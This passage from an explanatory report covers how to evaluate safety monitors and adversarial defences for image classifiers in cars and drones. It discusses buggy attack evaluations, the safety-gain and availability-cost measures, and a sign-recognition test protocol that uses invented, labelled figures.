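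Programming errors can also make an attack look weak. Another of the 13 defences counts how many steps PGD needs to change an image's label. In the designers' tests, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual classification loss but more than 32% with a different loss. Such a large gap is unusual, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it omitted the sign function from the standard PGD update. Their own attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

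*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a similar case, in which fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. In the original evaluation, the model was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step of FGSM, which was a warning sign. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion". A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so if the stronger attacker does worse, the test must have failed to find its best attack.

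Testers can look for such problems with a few simple checks.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Increase the perturbation budget | The attack succeeds less often |
| Use many steps instead of one | The attack succeeds less often |
| Give the attacker full knowledge of the detector | An attack that ignores the detector does better |
| Try an attack that needs no gradients | It does better than the gradient-based attack |
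| Add random noise of the same size | The noise causes more errors than the attack |
| Attack a deliberately weakened version of the defence | The attack finds nothing |

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) includes the check on the budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes the last check, in which testers modify the defence so that successful altered images are certain to exist, then run the original attack on it. If the attack can't find any of them, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

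An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which contains a longer checklist, calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues also note that, for any particular attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore treat existing attacks as a sanity check and recommend designing a new attack for each defence. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely by hand.

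### Safety gained and availability lost

An accepted error may be harmless in one situation and fatal in another, and an unnecessary stop can also be dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure a monitor by its effect on the whole system. For each input, they estimate a safety return R^S and a mission return R^M, which add up the safety and the progress that follow from the system's response. If f is the perception model, m its monitor and f* a model that makes no mistakes, then

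$$\begin{aligned}\text{Safety Gain}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f,m}-R^S_f\big]\\ \text{Residual Hazard}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}-R^S_{f,m}\big]\\ \text{Availability Cost}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f-R^M_{f,m}\big]\end{aligned}$$

In the simplest version, an image gets a safety return of 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong label and 1 otherwise. It gets a mission return of 0 if the monitor rejects a correct label and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 30 of those and 95 correctly labelled images. The Safety Gain is 0.03, the Residual Hazard is 0.02 and the Availability Cost is 0.095. The Safety Gain and Residual Hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, which here is 0.05.

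This version treats all errors as equally serious. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20 matters less than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. When they scored two systems by what happened to the vehicle, the monitors scored much worse.

| System | What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
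| Car avoiding a pedestrian | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car avoiding a pedestrian | Accidents and time stopped | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing in an emergency | Unsafe sites accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone landing in an emergency | Safety of the site finally used | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

In the car simulations, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or another disturbance degrades the image. The monitor removes about three-quarters of the hazard when judged on single images, with little loss of availability. Over the whole run, however, it prevents only half of the accidents and reduces the car's availability by 80%. The simulated car never restarts after an alarm, so one early false alarm keeps it stopped for the rest of the run. A car that could drive on would lose less availability. The accident figure is also uncertain,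 because only about 15% of the 53 runs had an accident without the monitor, so "half" means roughly four accidents out of eight.

The drone results differ because a false alarm can be unsafe. If the monitor rejects a good landing site and there is no other, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. A score that counts only accepted unsafe sites leaves out this risk.

Guerin and colleagues' measures are already in use. Dario and colleagues applied them to their runway-finding network, which makes errors on about 20% of images. Their three monitors together catch about half of the sources of error, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures to test a driving monitor and presents a safety assurance case for a scenario with a stopped car ahead. A survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning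 Perception Functions* (2024), describes how testers can run the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the failures the monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

All three measures are averages over the inputs the system is likely to receive. An adversary changes which inputs are likely, so testers need to calculate the measures separately for attacked inputs. Accepted errors then add to the Residual Hazard, and forced false alarms add to the Availability Cost.

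### What official guidance asks of monitors

Aviation has some of the most detailed official guidance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

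EASA also has a concept paper with guidance for machine-learning applications. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller says Issue 02 was published on 6 March 2024 and lists Issue 03 among the plans for 2024 to 2027.

Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise certification guidance for monitors in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*. A monitor must supervise the environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. These checks for novelty would detect that a system trained on clear mornings is now operating in rain, but they might not detect a sticker on a sign in good weather.

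ISO published PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which produced Armory, a software testbed for repeatable attacks on defences. A shared testbed makes results easier to compare, but Tramèr and colleagues' objection to fixed sets of attacks applies to it too. An assurance claim can describe the attacker's knowledge using the terms in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

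### A protocol for one car

The proposals and guidance can be combined into a single test. Suppose the classifier in the car from the opening example recognises 40 kinds of traffic sign, and its monitor can hand over to the controller that stops the car. A trial is one approach to one sign. The protocol has six steps:

1. Write down the claim and the adversary before testing. This adversary can cover up to a tenth of a sign with printed stickers, or pick an unaltered sign that the car misreads. They own the same model of car, so they can test ideas in private on a copy of its classifier and monitor. They can't alter the camera or its software. They may want the car to misread a sign or to stop for no reason.
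2. Freeze the classifier, monitor, threshold and fallback. If the manufacturer retrains any part, the tests start again.
3. Collect natural, selected and attacked inputs. Natural inputs are a random sample of the signs and weather that the car will meet, including signs outside the 40 classes. Selected inputs are unaltered signs that the testers find by searching for failures. Attacked inputs are randomly chosen signs with stickers designed to defeat this particular car.
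4. Count accepted errors and false alarms at the fixed threshold, as JOINT@5 does for accepted errors. Then replay the failures in a simulator to see which ones lead to a collision or a dangerous stop.
5. Run the checks on attack strength, and print some of the stickers to confirm that they work at different distances and in different light.
6. Give the work to testers who did not design the monitor and who have full access to its code. In all 13 of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, outsiders found a better attack than the designers had.

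The table shows some invented results.

| Inputs | Number | Accepted errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signs, randomly sampled | 3,000 | 0 | 30 |
| Signs outside the 40 classes, randomly sampled | 500 | 15 | – |
| Unaltered known signs, searched for failures | 100,000 | 40 | – |
| Known signs with stickers meant to cause an error | 300 | 24 | – |
| Known signs with stickers meant to trigger the monitor | 300 | – | 96 |

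The manufacturer claimed that this adversary could cause accepted errors at no more than 5% of signs. The stickers caused them at 24 of 300 signs, or 8%. The testers can be 95% confident that this attack works on at least 5.6% of such signs, so the claim is false.

If the stickers had worked on none of the 300 signs, the testers could be 95% confident that this attack works on less than about 1% of signs. That result would support the manufacturer's claim only to the extent that the testers could show a better attack was unlikely. A certificate could replace that argument for small pixel changes, but not for stickers this large.

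The monitor also raises false alarms, stopping the car at 1% of ordinary signs and at 32% of signs with stickers meant to cause them. A claim about accepted errors alone would omit these false alarms, and the manufacturer could make that claim easier to meet by choosing a stricter threshold that stops the car more often.

### What 3,000 trials can show

The strongest-looking result in the table is the absence of accepted errors in 3,000 random trials. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result satisfies

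$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, a common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Supporting a rate below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure. A single accepted error in the 3,000 trials would have raised the limit to about 0.16%.

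Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high. A car that passes 100 signs a day would act on a wrong label about once every ten days.

The trials also have to be independent. At ten frames a second, the camera delivers 3,000 frames in five minutes, but these might show only a few signs in the same light, so the protocol counts approaches to different signs instead of frames. If the manufacturer corrects a failure and repeats the test on the same 3,000 signs, zero failures no longer supports the limit, because the signs have influenced the design.

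Above all, the limit applies only to inputs sampled in the same way. In the table, a search through 100,000 unaltered signs found 40 that the car misreads and accepts, a rate of 0.04%. A car with that rate has about a 30% chance of completing 3,000 random trials without an accepted error, so the two results are compatible. An adversary could wait at one of those 40 signs for the car to misread it, even though a car on a random route would rarely pass one.

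In the simplest version of this, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, and those that increased the error rate on ordinary inputs were more vulnerable than a model with no defence. They conclude that increasing this error rate should count as making a system less secure.

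Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here and argues that the number of errors usually matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The altered images FGSM produces are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that random sampling would almost never include one, yet most undefended models misclassify them. The disagreement affects which defence to choose, but on either view random trials alone can't support a claim about an adversary.

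### Opponents with unknown methods

Testers can try only attacks they know or can invent, and the adversary may use something else. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it matters who has to commit first. If attackers have already settled on a method, the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender has to release the car first, the car's monitor has to withstand whatever attackers try afterwards. In spam filtering, both sides keep adapting, but a car may keep the same software for months.

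Keeping some attacks secret from the designers gives a partial answer. Dang and colleagues' findings about thresholds and unfamiliar threats suggest that a test using only attacks the designers already know will tend to overstate performance. For the car, the testers could hold back a whole type of attack, such as light projected onto a sign, until the manufacturer has finalized the threshold.

Evaluators should also report the result for each type of attack and the worst result overall. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the worst result across attacks as its measure of reliability. Even so, a test with hidden attacks shows only how the monitor performs against those particular attacks.

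No existing defence removes this uncertainty. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews more than a decade of work and concludes that no defence offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

A claim can at least state how much effort went into the search. A buyer or regulator can weigh a statement such as "Five specialists with full access to the code spent four weeks and caused accepted errors at 8% of signs", although it doesn't give the probability that a sixth specialist would do better. The claim also needs a date and a software version, because someone may publish a new attack the following month.

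The manufacturer can also reduce the harm an accepted error causes. Gilmer and colleagues note that stop signs sometimes blow over in the wind or are missing from junctions that should have them, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing signs. If it slows down at every junction and checks for crossing traffic, an attack that hides a stop sign is less likely to cause a crash, whatever method the attacker used.
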